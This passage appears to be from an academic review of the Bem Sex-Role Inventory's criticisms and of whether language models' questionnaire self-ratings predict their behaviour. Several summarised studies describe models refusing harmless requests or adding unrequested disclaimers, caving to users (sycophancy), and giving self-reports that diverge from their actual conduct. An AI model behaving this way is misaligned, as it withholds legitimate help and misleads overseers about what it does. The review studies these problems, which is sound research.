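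Another defence is purely statistical, since several narrow factors can themselves group into two broad ones. Blanchard-Fields and colleagues (1994) found seven narrow factors under two broader ones, although they regarded what the inventory measures as only one component of gender roles. Li, Bilimoria and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Role Characteristics and Entrepreneurial Self-Efficacy*, also found seven factors among 526 Chinese entrepreneurs. Four contained only masculine traits and three only feminine ones, so Bem's two lists stayed separate even though each split into several factors.

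Having more than two factors therefore does not invalidate the scales. The isolation of the words "masculine" and "feminine" from the other items is a more serious problem. Bem dropped both words from the short form, which made the scales tidier but removed the only two items that mention gender.

### Traits are not roles

Spence and Helmreich began with much the same view as Bem. Their Personal Attributes Questionnaire, published with Joy Stapp in 1975, also had separate masculine and feminine scales. They chose traits that students considered desirable in both sexes but more typical of one, and described the questionnaire as a measure of "sex-role attributes".

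Spence and Helmreich changed their minds because of their own data. They had given students both their trait questionnaire and the Attitudes toward Women Scale, which asks about the proper roles of men and women. If masculinity and femininity were general qualities, a very "feminine" woman should also have tended to hold traditional views about women's roles. The correlations were close to zero. Spence and Helmreich concluded that traits and roles are distinct, and that their questionnaire and Bem's both measured the instrumental and expressive traits their items plainly described, though they thought Bem's did so less cleanly.

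Spence later expanded this into a multifactorial theory of gender, which treats it as a collection of attributes that includes a person's sense of being male or female, personality traits, interests, attitudes to gender roles and everyday behaviour. Each attribute has its own causes and develops in its own way, so they are only weakly related. For example, a man may be tender, like football, hold conservative views on marriage and be secure in his sense of being male.

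The theory also explains why people's self-ratings on "masculine" and "feminine" follow such a different pattern from their ratings on the rest of Bem's list. Spence proposed that people who call themselves masculine or feminine are mostly expressing a basic sense of belonging to their sex, which they acquire early in childhood and which few of them could put into words. A woman can therefore rate herself 7 on "feminine" and 3 on "yielding" without contradiction.

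Later research has mostly supported Spence. Spence and a colleague (1996) gave several gender-related measures to children in a Texas school district, and the correlations fitted the multifactorial theory better than either gender schema theory or a model with just masculinity and femininity. García-Sánchez, Almendros and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sexist Attitudes and Gender Stereotypes Linked?*, tested the theories against each other by giving 700 Spanish psychology students a 12-item version of the Bem inventory and three measures of sexist attitudes. As they read Bem's theory, masculine men and feminine women should have held more sexist views, whereas Spence's theory predicted no direct relationship. They found no evidence of a link, though their sample was narrow. Three-quarters of the students were women, and the researchers included only students who reported being heterosexual.

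In *Instrumental and Expressive Traits, Trait Stereotypes, and Sexist Attitudes* (2000), Spence and Camille Buckner found, as expected, no relationship between women's self-rated traits and how egalitarian their views were, but men who rated themselves as more expressive held somewhat more egalitarian views. The correlations were modest and appeared in two large samples. The parts of gender are therefore better described as weakly related than as unrelated.

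Spence's allies Tellegen and Lubinski (1983), in *Some Methodological Comments on Labels, Traits, Interaction, and Types*, agreed that psychologists had misused the labels "masculinity" and "femininity" for scales of narrower traits such as dominance and nurturance. They still thought researchers could study broader concepts such as androgyny or gender identity if they used statistical methods that combine several measures.

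### Sex as part of the situation

Locksley and Colten objected to the assumption, shared by Bem and Spence, that traits are properties a person carries around and that a questionnaire can record them separately from the person's sex. Locksley and Colten argued that this separation is impossible because sex is a constant feature of the situations people live in. It affects which jobs and duties they get, how others treat them and what happens when they behave in a certain way.

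Suppose a man and a woman both rate themselves 6 on "assertive". The woman may be thinking of speaking up in meetings where people expect her to stay quiet, and the man of speaking up where people expect him to. Each may also be comparing themselves with others of their own sex. The inventory gives them the same score for different conduct under different pressures. By the same reasoning, nobody can be androgynous in the sense of having a personality free of sex roles, because other people keep responding to them as a man or a woman.

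Some later findings fit this argument. *Gender expression appraisals in introductory physics courses* (Li and Leibnitz, 2026) cites research in which people who did care work saw themselves as more feminine and people who did farm work saw themselves as more masculine. If work can shift self-descriptions, a score partly reflects the respondent's circumstances.

The argument is weaker as an objection to measurement in general, because circumstances shape people's answers to every personality questionnaire, and psychologists do not usually conclude that personality is unmeasurable. The argument does count against treating a score as a measure of something inside the person that would stay the same if everyone else stopped caring about sex.

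Bem later made a related criticism of her own concept, androgyny. In *The Lenses of Gender* (1993), she described a culture's assumptions about men and women, including the habits of treating the male as the standard and dividing nearly everything into masculine and feminine. She faulted androgyny for directing attention to individuals instead of to institutions and inequality. She also thought it reinforced the division she had hoped to weaken, because calling a person "both masculine and feminine" assumes that assertiveness counts as male and tenderness as female.

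### Does androgyny add anything?

Bem had expected androgynous people to be better adjusted as well as more flexible, and for a time the evidence seemed to support this. In 1982, Marylee Taylor and Judith Hall showed why that evidence might be misleading. People who score high on both scales can appear the best adjusted even if the combination itself has no benefit.

The difference is easiest to see in an equation. Let *Y* be an outcome such as self-esteem, and let *M* and *F* be the masculinity and femininity scores:

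$$Y = b_0 + b_1 M + b_2 F + b_3 (M \times F)$$

Here $b_1$ is the benefit of masculinity and $b_2$ the benefit of femininity. The last term, called an interaction, captures any additional effect of having both. Androgyny is a useful concept in its own right only if $b_3$ is above zero. Otherwise, "androgynous" just describes people who get both separate benefits.

Take an invented case in which the average self-esteem of undifferentiated people is 50, high masculinity adds 10 points and high femininity adds 2.

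| Group | Self-esteem with separate effects only |
|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | 50 |
| Feminine | 52 |
| Masculine | 60 |
| Androgynous | 62 |

The androgynous group's average of 62 is the highest of the four, but it is exactly what the two separate effects add up to, and masculinity accounts for most of it. A researcher who compared only the four groups might credit androgyny instead. The same arithmetic could explain why Bem found in 1977 that people low on both scales had lower self-esteem than people high on both. This explanation differs from her original idea that balance is what matters, because then the undifferentiated group would have the same average as the androgynous group.

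Real data show the same pattern as the table. *Two Traditions of Research on Gender Identity* (Wood and Eagly, 2015) summarises four meta-analyses of mental health, well-being and self-esteem, one of them by Taylor and Hall. Masculinity had small to moderate positive relationships with these outcomes, and femininity had weak ones. None of the meta-analyses found that androgyny had an advantage beyond the sum of the effects of masculinity and femininity.

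Bem had suggested in 1977 that researchers analyse the two scores by multiple regression, the method behind the equation above, without sorting people into classes. Pedhazur and Tetenbaum quoted this advice and asked what place it left for androgyny. Claims that androgyny is beneficial still appear. Carver and colleagues, for example, describe a study of older Canadians that linked it to life satisfaction and general well-being. The additive account also predicts this link, so the link can't show whether androgyny has a benefit beyond the separate effects of the two scores.

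Even the advantage that masculinity seems to give in self-esteem and well-being may come partly from how questionnaires measure them. Wood and Eagly point out that these measures give a lot of weight to self-confidence and achievement, which are close to Bem's masculine traits. When other researchers asked Canadians and Australians about separate parts of their self-image, femininity predicted a favourable view of their family relations, while masculinity predicted a favourable view of their physical abilities and problem solving.

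### Norms from the 1970s

In 1997 Jean Twenge collected 63 samples of American undergraduates who had taken the Bem inventory. Women's average masculinity scores rose steadily, with a correlation of .74 between a sample's average and the year of testing. Men's rose too, but less consistently (.47). Women's femininity scores showed no trend. The correlations measure how consistently scores rose across samples, not how much.

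Kristin Donnelly and Twenge reported in 2017 that American women's femininity scores fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation between 1993 and 2012, while their masculinity scores stopped rising. Men's scores did not change significantly over those years.

In a study published in 2000, Spence and Buckner found that men and women had converged on many instrumental traits. Students rated themselves on 22 instrumental and 16 expressive traits from the two questionnaires. Women still rated themselves higher than men on every expressive trait, but the sexes differed significantly on only 41% of the instrumental ones.

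Bem selected traits by how desirable they were for each sex, not by who claimed them, so a change in how women describe themselves does not by itself undermine her lists. The relevant check is to repeat her desirability ratings, and the results conflict. In *Assessing the Current Validity of the Bem Sex-Role Inventory* (1998), Cheryl Holt and Jon Ellis confirmed all but two of the traits, though they saw signs that the distinctions were weakening. Two years later, Carol Auster and Susan Ohm reported that 18 of the 20 feminine traits still met Bem's standard, but only eight of the 20 masculine traits. Spence and Buckner instead had students rate the typical man and the typical woman, and the students still held significant stereotypes on all but two of the 38 traits. Evidently, people can still think men are more assertive after they stop thinking assertiveness is more desirable in men.

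Both kinds of change affect the labels. If a researcher uses Bem's original medians, more women will count as "masculine" or "androgynous" than in the 1970s because more women now describe themselves with instrumental traits. New medians correct for this, but not for traits that are no longer linked to gender. "Analytical" would still add to the masculinity score in a society that valued it equally in men and women.

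### Other countries

Comparing populations requires both a careful translation and measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the measured attribute in the same way in both groups. If "yielding" suggests weakness in one country and good manners in another, equal ratings do not indicate equal femininity. Li and Leibnitz note that some East Asian cultures treat modesty and self-restraint as masculine virtues, although Westerners often regard them as feminine.

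Reviewers disagree about how well the inventory works across cultures. *Interactive effects of culture and sex hormones on the sex role self-concept* (Pletzer, Petasis and colleagues, 2015) lists studies in which the items behaved differently across cultures and over time. Carver and colleagues are more favourable, reporting good results in Zimbabwe, Japan and China after researchers removed a few items that did not fit the local culture. Removing items helps a scale work in one country, but scores from different countries then no longer come from the same test.

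Carver and colleagues' own study of older Brazilians was less encouraging. "Tender" did not group with the other feminine traits, so they dropped it. They had predicted that men would be over-represented in the masculine class and women in the feminine class, but the sexes came out much alike. They attributed this to the difference between sex and gender role, and still called the inventory apparently valid. They would presumably have counted a successful prediction in its favour too, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against it.

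### Why researchers still use the scales

Users of the inventory often cite its reliability, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha. This statistic normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. Many researchers treat .70 as the minimum. The table gives alphas for Bem's two original college samples, Spanish students (García-Sánchez and colleagues), Chinese entrepreneurs (Li and colleagues) and older Brazilians (Carver and colleagues).

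| Respondents | Version | Masculinity | Femininity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students | 60 items | .86 | .80 |
| Foothill students | 60 items | .86 | .82 |
| Spanish students | 12 items | .80 | .79 (men), .82 (women) |
| Chinese entrepreneurs | masculine and feminine items only | .84 | .77 |
| Brazilians aged 65 and over | 12 items, one dropped | .51 | .66 |

Apart from the last row, these are respectable figures. They do not answer Pedhazur and Tetenbaum, however, because a high alpha does not require a single underlying quality. For items with equal variances, alpha depends only on the number of items *k* and their average correlation $\bar{r}$:

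$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

In a 20-item scale with two equal halves, traits might correlate at .40 within each half and not at all between halves. The average correlation would then be about .19 and alpha would be .82, the same as for femininity at Foothill. A scale that mixed dominance with self-reliance could therefore appear internally consistent.

Wood and Eagly offer a better defence, based on what the scores predict. They apply the principle of compatibility from research on attitudes, which holds that a measure predicts behaviour well only when both concern the same subject and are about equally general. Masculinity scores should therefore predict assertive and competitive behaviour, and femininity scores should predict kind and emotionally expressive behaviour, but neither should predict views on women's rights. They cite evidence that masculine traits correlate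 with career success, and feminine traits with involvement in family life and satisfaction in close relationships. They argue that low correlations are common partly because researchers have used very broad scores to predict one or two specific acts.

On this defence, the near-zero correlations that troubled Spence are not a failure, because attitudes to gender roles were never the right thing to predict. But accepting the defence means conceding much of her argument, because the successful predictions are ones anybody would make from the words "assertive" and "compassionate" without mentioning gender. Wood and Eagly still count such traits as part of gender identity, because cultures associate them with women and men and people make them part of how they see themselves. They acknowledge that respondents may not see the items as masculine or feminine, and that the gender in the score comes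 from researchers' assumptions.

### Asking people directly

A simpler way to find out how masculine or feminine people consider themselves is to ask them. Wood and Eagly describe a second research tradition with a similar approach, in which researchers ask people how far they see themselves as typical or ideal members of their sex, or how important being a woman or a man is to them. These measures better predict reactions to groups, such as favouring one's own.

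Pletzer and colleagues asked respondents to rate their masculinity and their femininity directly on a scale from 1 to 9, once each in comparison with men, with women and with everybody. This removes one of the difficulties that Locksley and Colten's argument raises, because respondents no longer have to guess the comparison group. People in two of the three samples could also explain their ratings, and the researchers sorted the explanations into seven categories. Personality was only one category, and the others included the body, beauty, activities and social contacts, none of which Bem's traits cover much.

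The sociologist Devon Magliozzi and colleagues introduced a different version, with one 7-point scale for femininity and another for masculinity. Respondents answer once for how they see themselves and once for how they think others see them. Li and Leibnitz added a scale for androgyny and used this version in physics courses at two American universities. Students of the same gender varied widely in their ratings, and many thought others saw them differently from how they saw themselves. Leibnitz and Li (2026), in *Investigating students' gender expression and its relation to sense of belonging*, then interviewed 26 students about these gaps. The students commonly explained them by saying that other people did not know them well or had different ideas about gender.

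*Reviving Androgyny* describes research that revises Bem's concept in a similar way. The research defines androgyny as feeling similar to both genders and does not use the list of traits.

Direct ratings use only one item for each quality, and people may interpret it differently. If two people both choose 5 for "feminine," one may be thinking of clothes and the other of patience. The Bem inventory has the opposite problem, because it applies to everybody a single definition that came from Stanford undergraduates in 1972. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know about people's traits or about their own understanding of their gender.

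### Which objections apply to any respondent

The objections to Bem's choice and naming of traits apply to any respondent, human or machine. Claiming to be "assertive" and "self-reliant" raises a respondent's masculinity score, and denying being "gullible" lowers its femininity score. Spence's relabelling also applies to models. When Barua and colleagues called GPT-4 "slightly masculine", their evidence was that it had rated itself a little higher on a mostly instrumental list than on a mostly expressive one. Calling the first list "masculine" means only that American students once considered its items more desirable in men. The age of those norms therefore matters whether the respondent is a student or a program.

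The factor analyses apply only in part to language models. They use correlations across people, so they do not show whether dominance and self-reliance also separate in models' answers, or whether the items "masculine" and "feminine" also separate from the rest. Researchers would have to test this on the models' own answers. They would also need to establish measurement invariance before treating the gap between a model and the Montreal workers as a difference in masculinity.

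Other objections apply only to people. Locksley and Colten's argument applies to respondents whom others treat as men or women, and Spence's explanation of the words "masculine" and "feminine" assumes that respondents have had a sense of belonging to a sex since childhood. Taylor and Hall's arithmetic could be applied to any outcome, but the findings behind it are about human self-esteem and mental health.

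## The view that the scores describe how a model behaves

On the most favourable view of the Bem scores, a model's assertiveness or warmth is what philosophers call a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Fragility is also a disposition. Glass tends to break when something hits it, and it can have this tendency without feeling anything. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, define behavioural dispositions as the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts, and they set aside the question of whether models have feelings. If a model usually keeps its position when users push back, it is assertive in this sense, and a high self-rating on "assertive" is accurate.

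Assistants are good candidates for such dispositions because developers train them to behave in a recognisable way. *The Personality Illusion* shows that this training also affects self-description. It compares base models with their assistant versions on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on self-regulation. The assistants rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Between repeated runs, their scores varied 40% less for the Big Five and 45% less for self-regulation. Among the assistants, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people.

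A questionnaire would also take much less time and effort than watching a model at work. Sixty ratings take seconds to collect, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues needed more than 20,000 judgements from 550 people to compare models' advice with human preferences. If Bem scores predicted behaviour, a company could use them to choose one model for negotiating with suppliers and another for answering distressed customers.

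### Assigned roles

Huang and colleagues tried to show that their questionnaires, taken together, track behaviour. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the five roles described earlier, from helpful assistant to psychopath. In each role, the model answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which have one best answer, and questions from SafetyQA, which may draw out harmful text. GPT-4 judged whether each SafetyQA reply was safe. Huang and colleagues compared the results with scores for the "dark" personality traits and with a scale called Lying.

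| Role | Machiavellianism (1 to 9) | Psychopathy (1 to 9) | Lying (0 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 5.4 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary person | 2.8 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Hero | 2.9 | 2.6 | 17.6 |
| Liar | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Psychopath | 8.4 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

The liar and psychopath roles had the highest dark-trait scores and also produced more toxic text. Accuracy on TruthfulQA changed little between roles, except for the liar, whose accuracy was low. Huang and colleagues concluded that the scales had satisfactory validity for language models.

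The conclusion is too strong, because the role instruction alone could have produced both results. A model told to be a psychopath has plenty of text to draw on about how psychopaths fill in questionnaires and how they talk. The agreement shows that GPT-3.5-turbo could play a part consistently, but not that two models with different scores in their ordinary assistant role would behave differently.

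The Lying column also shows that a scale's name can mislead. The scale is meant to detect socially desirable responding, so respondents score high by claiming virtues that almost nobody has, such as having only good habits. The hero role therefore got the highest score, and the liar role got one of the lowest even though it gave the least accurate answers.

Huang and colleagues did not use the Bem scores in this check. But in the role results given earlier, the femininity score was lowest for the psychopath and the liar, the two roles with the most toxic output. The masculinity score was nearly the same for the psychopath and the hero. The femininity result may be the closest that published work comes to linking a model's Bem score to its behaviour, but it has the same weakness as the rest of the check.

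### Changing a model from the inside

Better evidence that models have something like dispositions comes from steering, or changing a model's internal activity while it writes. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) looked for directions in these lists that correspond to psychological traits.

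For each trait they generated 500 first-person statements that express it and 500 that express its opposite. They presented each statement as the model's own answer to "Tell me about yourself" and recorded the activity in every layer. Write $\mu^{+}$ for the average activity over the first 500 statements and $\mu^{-}$ for the average over the other 500. Their most successful method takes half the difference between the averages and adds a multiple of it to the layer's activity $h$ as the model writes:

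$$v = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{2}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value steers away from the trait. Blas and colleagues tested this on 14 models, mainly by describing a situation and asking what the model would do. In 11 of the models, steering changed the expression of the Big Five traits between 3.6% and 16.4% more than a well-established prompting method did. Expression of the target trait rose or fell roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ in 96% of the cases they analysed.

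They also steered models towards conformity to masculine and to feminine norms, using two questionnaires about how far people follow their culture's expectations of men and women. In one example, they switched from feminine norms to sadism to masculine norms while Llama-3.1-8B was writing one essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. The essay begins with love, care and connection, turns to a father who enjoys cruelty, and ends with his "steely resolve". They had to adjust the steering strength by hand and judged the gender-norm results only by reading them. They report numerical steering results only for the Big Five.

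Steering supports part of the favourable view, because it shows that something inside these models affects their writing in a graded way and can make it more stereotypically masculine or feminine. In written replies, the effect was usually strongest in the middle layers and grew when Blas and colleagues intervened on more of the tokens, but they found no such pattern in multiple-choice answers to a Big Five questionnaire. A model can evidently have a trait that affects its writing even if a questionnaire doesn't measure that trait well.

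### Bem's experiments and their closest equivalents

In Bem's group-pressure experiment, published in 1975, students judged how funny some cartoons were after hearing what they thought were other students' opinions. The opinions were recordings, and some called funny cartoons unfunny or unfunny cartoons funny. Masculine and androgynous students went along with the false opinions less often than feminine students did.

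The kitten experiment, in the same paper, only partly supported Bem's predictions. Masculine men played with the kitten less than other men, as predicted, but feminine women were less responsive to it than androgynous women. In 1976, Bem, Wendy Martyna and Carol Watson tested two more situations. In one, participants spent time with a baby. In the other, they talked with a student working for the experimenters, who described being lonely after recently changing colleges. Feminine and androgynous participants were more nurturing than masculine ones.

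A similar test for language models would first collect their Bem scores and then observe their behaviour in separate conversations. The table lists suggestions for the closest equivalents.

| Bem's situation | Possible test for a model | Score that should predict the result |
|---|---|---|
| Other people contradict the participant's opinion | A user disagrees with the model on a question that has no correct answer | Masculinity |
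| A kitten | No close equivalent | Femininity |
| A baby | No close equivalent | Femininity |
| A lonely student | A user writes about having no friends, and people rate the warmth of the replies | Femininity |

Versions of the first test already exist. *The Personality Illusion* gave models moral dilemmas with no objectively correct answer, then repeated each dilemma preceded by a user's opposing opinion. It measured how often the model changed its answer to match the user's, which is known as sycophancy. This is a good parallel to Bem's cartoons, except that her participants faced several apparent equals, while the model faces one user, whom it has been trained to help.

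It is harder to find equivalents for the kitten and the baby in Bem's experiments, because Bem was interested in what people physically did and how they used their free time. A model can write about a kitten, but it can't choose to pick one up when it has nothing else to do.

A test also needs more models than the five covered by the published Bem scores. With five models, a correlation would have to exceed about .88 to be statistically significant, whereas with 25 about .40 would be enough. Nobody has yet run such a test with the Bem inventory, so the evidence has to come from other questionnaires.

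### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

*The Personality Illusion* tested the behaviour of 12 assistants, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Besides the sycophancy test, it used a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and factual questions on which the model had to state its confidence twice. It then checked whether the questionnaire scores were associated with behaviour in the directions known from research on people.

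About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The larger models seemed to do somewhat better, but only Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model was clearly above chance, at 82%.

Persona prompts widened the gap between self-ratings and behaviour. Telling the models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness but produced little consistent change in how often they gave in to the user. Telling them to show self-control raised their self-rated self-regulation but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking. This weakens Huang and colleagues' argument from assigned roles. An extreme role such as "psychopath" may change both questionnaire answers and behaviour, while an ordinary trait instruction mostly changes the answers.

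This comparison was a hard test of the questionnaires. Each model's runs differed only in temperature, random variation and small changes to the standing instructions, and the model answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations. If a model rated itself slightly more agreeable than usual because of a chance choice of tokens, there was little reason to expect it to be more agreeable in another conversation. Questionnaire scores are more likely to match behavior when different models are compared.

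### Comparing 25 models

Taubenfeld and colleagues made such a comparison for assertiveness, empathy, emotion regulation and impulsiveness. The first two traits are close to the main themes of Bem's two lists. They reworded statements from established questionnaires as statements about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that an upset person should do so. For each of 155 statements, they had a model write 16 short dilemmas in which one action fitted the statement and the other went against it. After human checks, 2,262 dilemmas remained.

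Each of the 25 models was told to recommend exactly one action and answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words. Another model then matched each reply to one of the dilemma's two actions. For the comparison with self-ratings, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of their human raters agreed, so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's own tendency.

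The self-ratings predicted behavior poorly. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to half of a set of specially written dilemmas. More seriously, the self-ratings often ranked the models in the wrong order on a trait. For some models and traits, stronger agreement with a statement even went with following it less often.

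The models nevertheless behaved very consistently. On dilemmas that split the human raters evenly, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its answers on average. These are stable dispositions of the kind the favourable view requires, but the self-ratings did not reveal them. The models also largely agreed with one another, which leaves less variation between them for any questionnaire to detect.

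These tests measure the advice a model gives, which can differ from its own behavior. In one dilemma, a colleague was spreading lies about the user's work. Gemini 3 Flash recommended letting it go, although 80% of the human raters preferred confronting the colleague at once. A model that gives such unassertive advice might still defend its own answers stubbornly.

### A questionnaire written for language models

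The trouble may be that these questionnaires were written for people, and human trait words describe the differences between chatbots poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, with each item in a new conversation.

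The answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93 for every scale and the same five groups in both halves of the data.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The judges' and people's ratings of the models agreed moderately, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average.

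| Scale | Self-description and human ratings | Judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |

Noisy human ratings can't explain the result. If the human ratings of a quality have reliability $r_{yy}$, even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at no more than about $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$. For guardedness, the reliability was .62, so the correlation could have reached .79, but it was −.14. The correlation for verbosity was much higher, at .40 out of a possible .56, but even this is uncertain with only 25 models. Self-rated verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

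Boldness is the scale closest to Bem's masculine traits, since a high scorer is confident, original and opinionated. People could see differences in boldness between the models, but the models' own ratings barely reflected them. A similar gap seems likely for Bem's items "assertive" and "has leadership abilities", though this is an inference from one questionnaire to another.

Contreras also found that, on responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with ratings from model judges but at only .18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only model judges to save money might have concluded that the questionnaire worked, and a test of the Bem scores could go wrong in the same way.

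### Sexism scores and reference letters

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and compared the answers to each with the models' behaviour in a realistic task. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates and counted gender-stereotyped words. For racism, they checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. For morality, they used requests for advice.

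As in people, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of .47. But models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote of one female candidate's "warm and generous spirit", and "warm" is one of Bem's feminine traits. The morality scores had at best a weak positive relationship with the models' advice.

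This is a warning against validating the Bem inventory by comparing it with other questionnaires. Scores on two questionnaires can agree because a model describes itself consistently, even if neither score has much to do with how the model behaves.

The negative relationship may not carry over to Bem's traits. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Words like "gentle" and "analytical" are much less likely to trigger it. The Bem scores might therefore be less misleading than the sexism scores, although response bias could still affect them.

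### Asking about a specific intention

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team as *The Personality Illusion*, examines whether the earlier study used the wrong kind of questionnaire. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular act at more than about .20, while stated intentions correlate at about .47 when the question specifies the act and its circumstances. The paper therefore compares the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which intentions lead to actions and depend on the person's attitude to the act, perceived social pressure and how much control the person feels they have.

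A broad item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while a specific one is about whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully when it makes risky decisions in a particular card game.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They measured honesty by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how consistent that confidence was on review. They ran each model through 54 combinations of settings and question versions per task. In half of the experiment, the model answered the questions and did the task in one conversation, so it could draw on its earlier answers. In the other half, it did the task in a new conversation. They did not tell the model in either half to act consistently with its answers.

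Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of .40 across the three tasks other than implicit bias, which is within the range found in people. On those tasks, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only three were significant, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

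With the implicit-bias task included, the average fell to .25. On that task, models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the task to differ from the others, because the theory concerns deliberate acts and people's unconscious associations often conflict with their stated views. That is a good theoretical reason to leave the task out, but anyone who relied on the models' stated intentions would still have been misled about their bias.

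Self-description predicted behaviour much less well when the two were measured in separate conversations. The table gives the correlation between them in each arrangement. The last column gives the correlation between a model's behaviour with the questionnaire in the same conversation and its behaviour without it, which shows how far its behaviour stayed the same.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
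|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The link stayed clearly positive overall in only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B. In Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, it fell from .72 to −.14.

The problem is clearest for sycophancy. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questions had influenced the behaviour. They had written the questions for each task in two opposite versions, for example one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains. A model asked to evaluate one of these policies tended to adopt it for the rest of the conversation. Some of the agreement within a conversation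 therefore came from the model following the question much as it would follow an instruction.

Honesty is the best case for a real disposition, because most of the link between self-description and behaviour remained in a new conversation. Persona prompts with thirty different character descriptions made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but no model gained a reliable link with behaviour that it had lacked before. For honesty, the link weakened from .53 to .38.

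*AgentHabit* (2026) also found that models' answers to specific questions about their behaviour were partly accurate. It asked 14 models to choose the option that best described their usual behaviour in 23 respects, such as what they do when they can't meet all the conditions of a request, and compared the answers with records of the models carrying out everyday tasks. The models picked their own most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice.

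### Why Bem's traits are at a disadvantage

None of these behavioural comparisons included the Bem inventory. Huang and colleagues had role scores from it but left them out of their comparison. Any conclusion about the inventory is therefore an inference from other results, and those results support two different conclusions.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that better questions produced a clear link between a model's statements about itself and its behaviour. For honesty, the link mostly held when the conversation changed. Defenders of self-description can therefore reply to sceptics that the failures in *The Personality Illusion* do not prove that such statements are always uninformative.

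But the reply doesn't help a measure like Bem's, because her traits are broad. "Assertive" and "compassionate" don't specify towards whom, about what or in which situation, much like the Big Five items that failed even within one conversation. Huang and colleagues and Barua and colleagues also reported their Bem scores as general facts about a model. People would want to apply such facts to later conversations that don't include the questionnaire, but most of the link between scores and behavior disappeared under that condition.

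A defender could object that a single card game is an unfair test of a broad trait. The principle of compatibility, mentioned earlier in connection with Wood and Eagly, implies that a general measure should predict a general pattern of behaviour. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a trait correlates at $r$ with each of $n$ acts, and the acts correlate with one another at $\rho$ on average. If the acts vary equally, the trait's correlation with their average is

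$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = .20$, $\rho = .10$ and 20 acts, $R$ is about .53. A trait that barely predicts a single act can therefore predict a person's average conduct fairly well.

This is a good objection to relying only on the Big Five results from Kocielnik and colleagues. It is weaker against Contreras, who averaged ratings over many replies from each model, and against Taubenfeld and colleagues, who averaged over many dilemmas. Both tests should suit broad self-descriptions, but the predictions were still poor. A model's masculinity and femininity scores on the Bem inventory would therefore probably predict its behaviour weakly, if at all. A direct test could still show otherwise, particularly for traits that are easy to observe in text, such as "does not use harsh language".

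Someone who wants to know how a model will behave could also rewrite Bem's traits as specific intentions. The questions below are invented examples.

| Bem's trait | Question about a specific intention |
|---|---|
| Assertive | If a user rejects my correct answer without giving a reason, do I intend to keep it? |
| Willing to take risks | If I am unsure whether a command will delete a user's files, do I intend to run it? |
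| Compassionate | If a user mentions a death in the family while asking about a form, do I intend to acknowledge it? |

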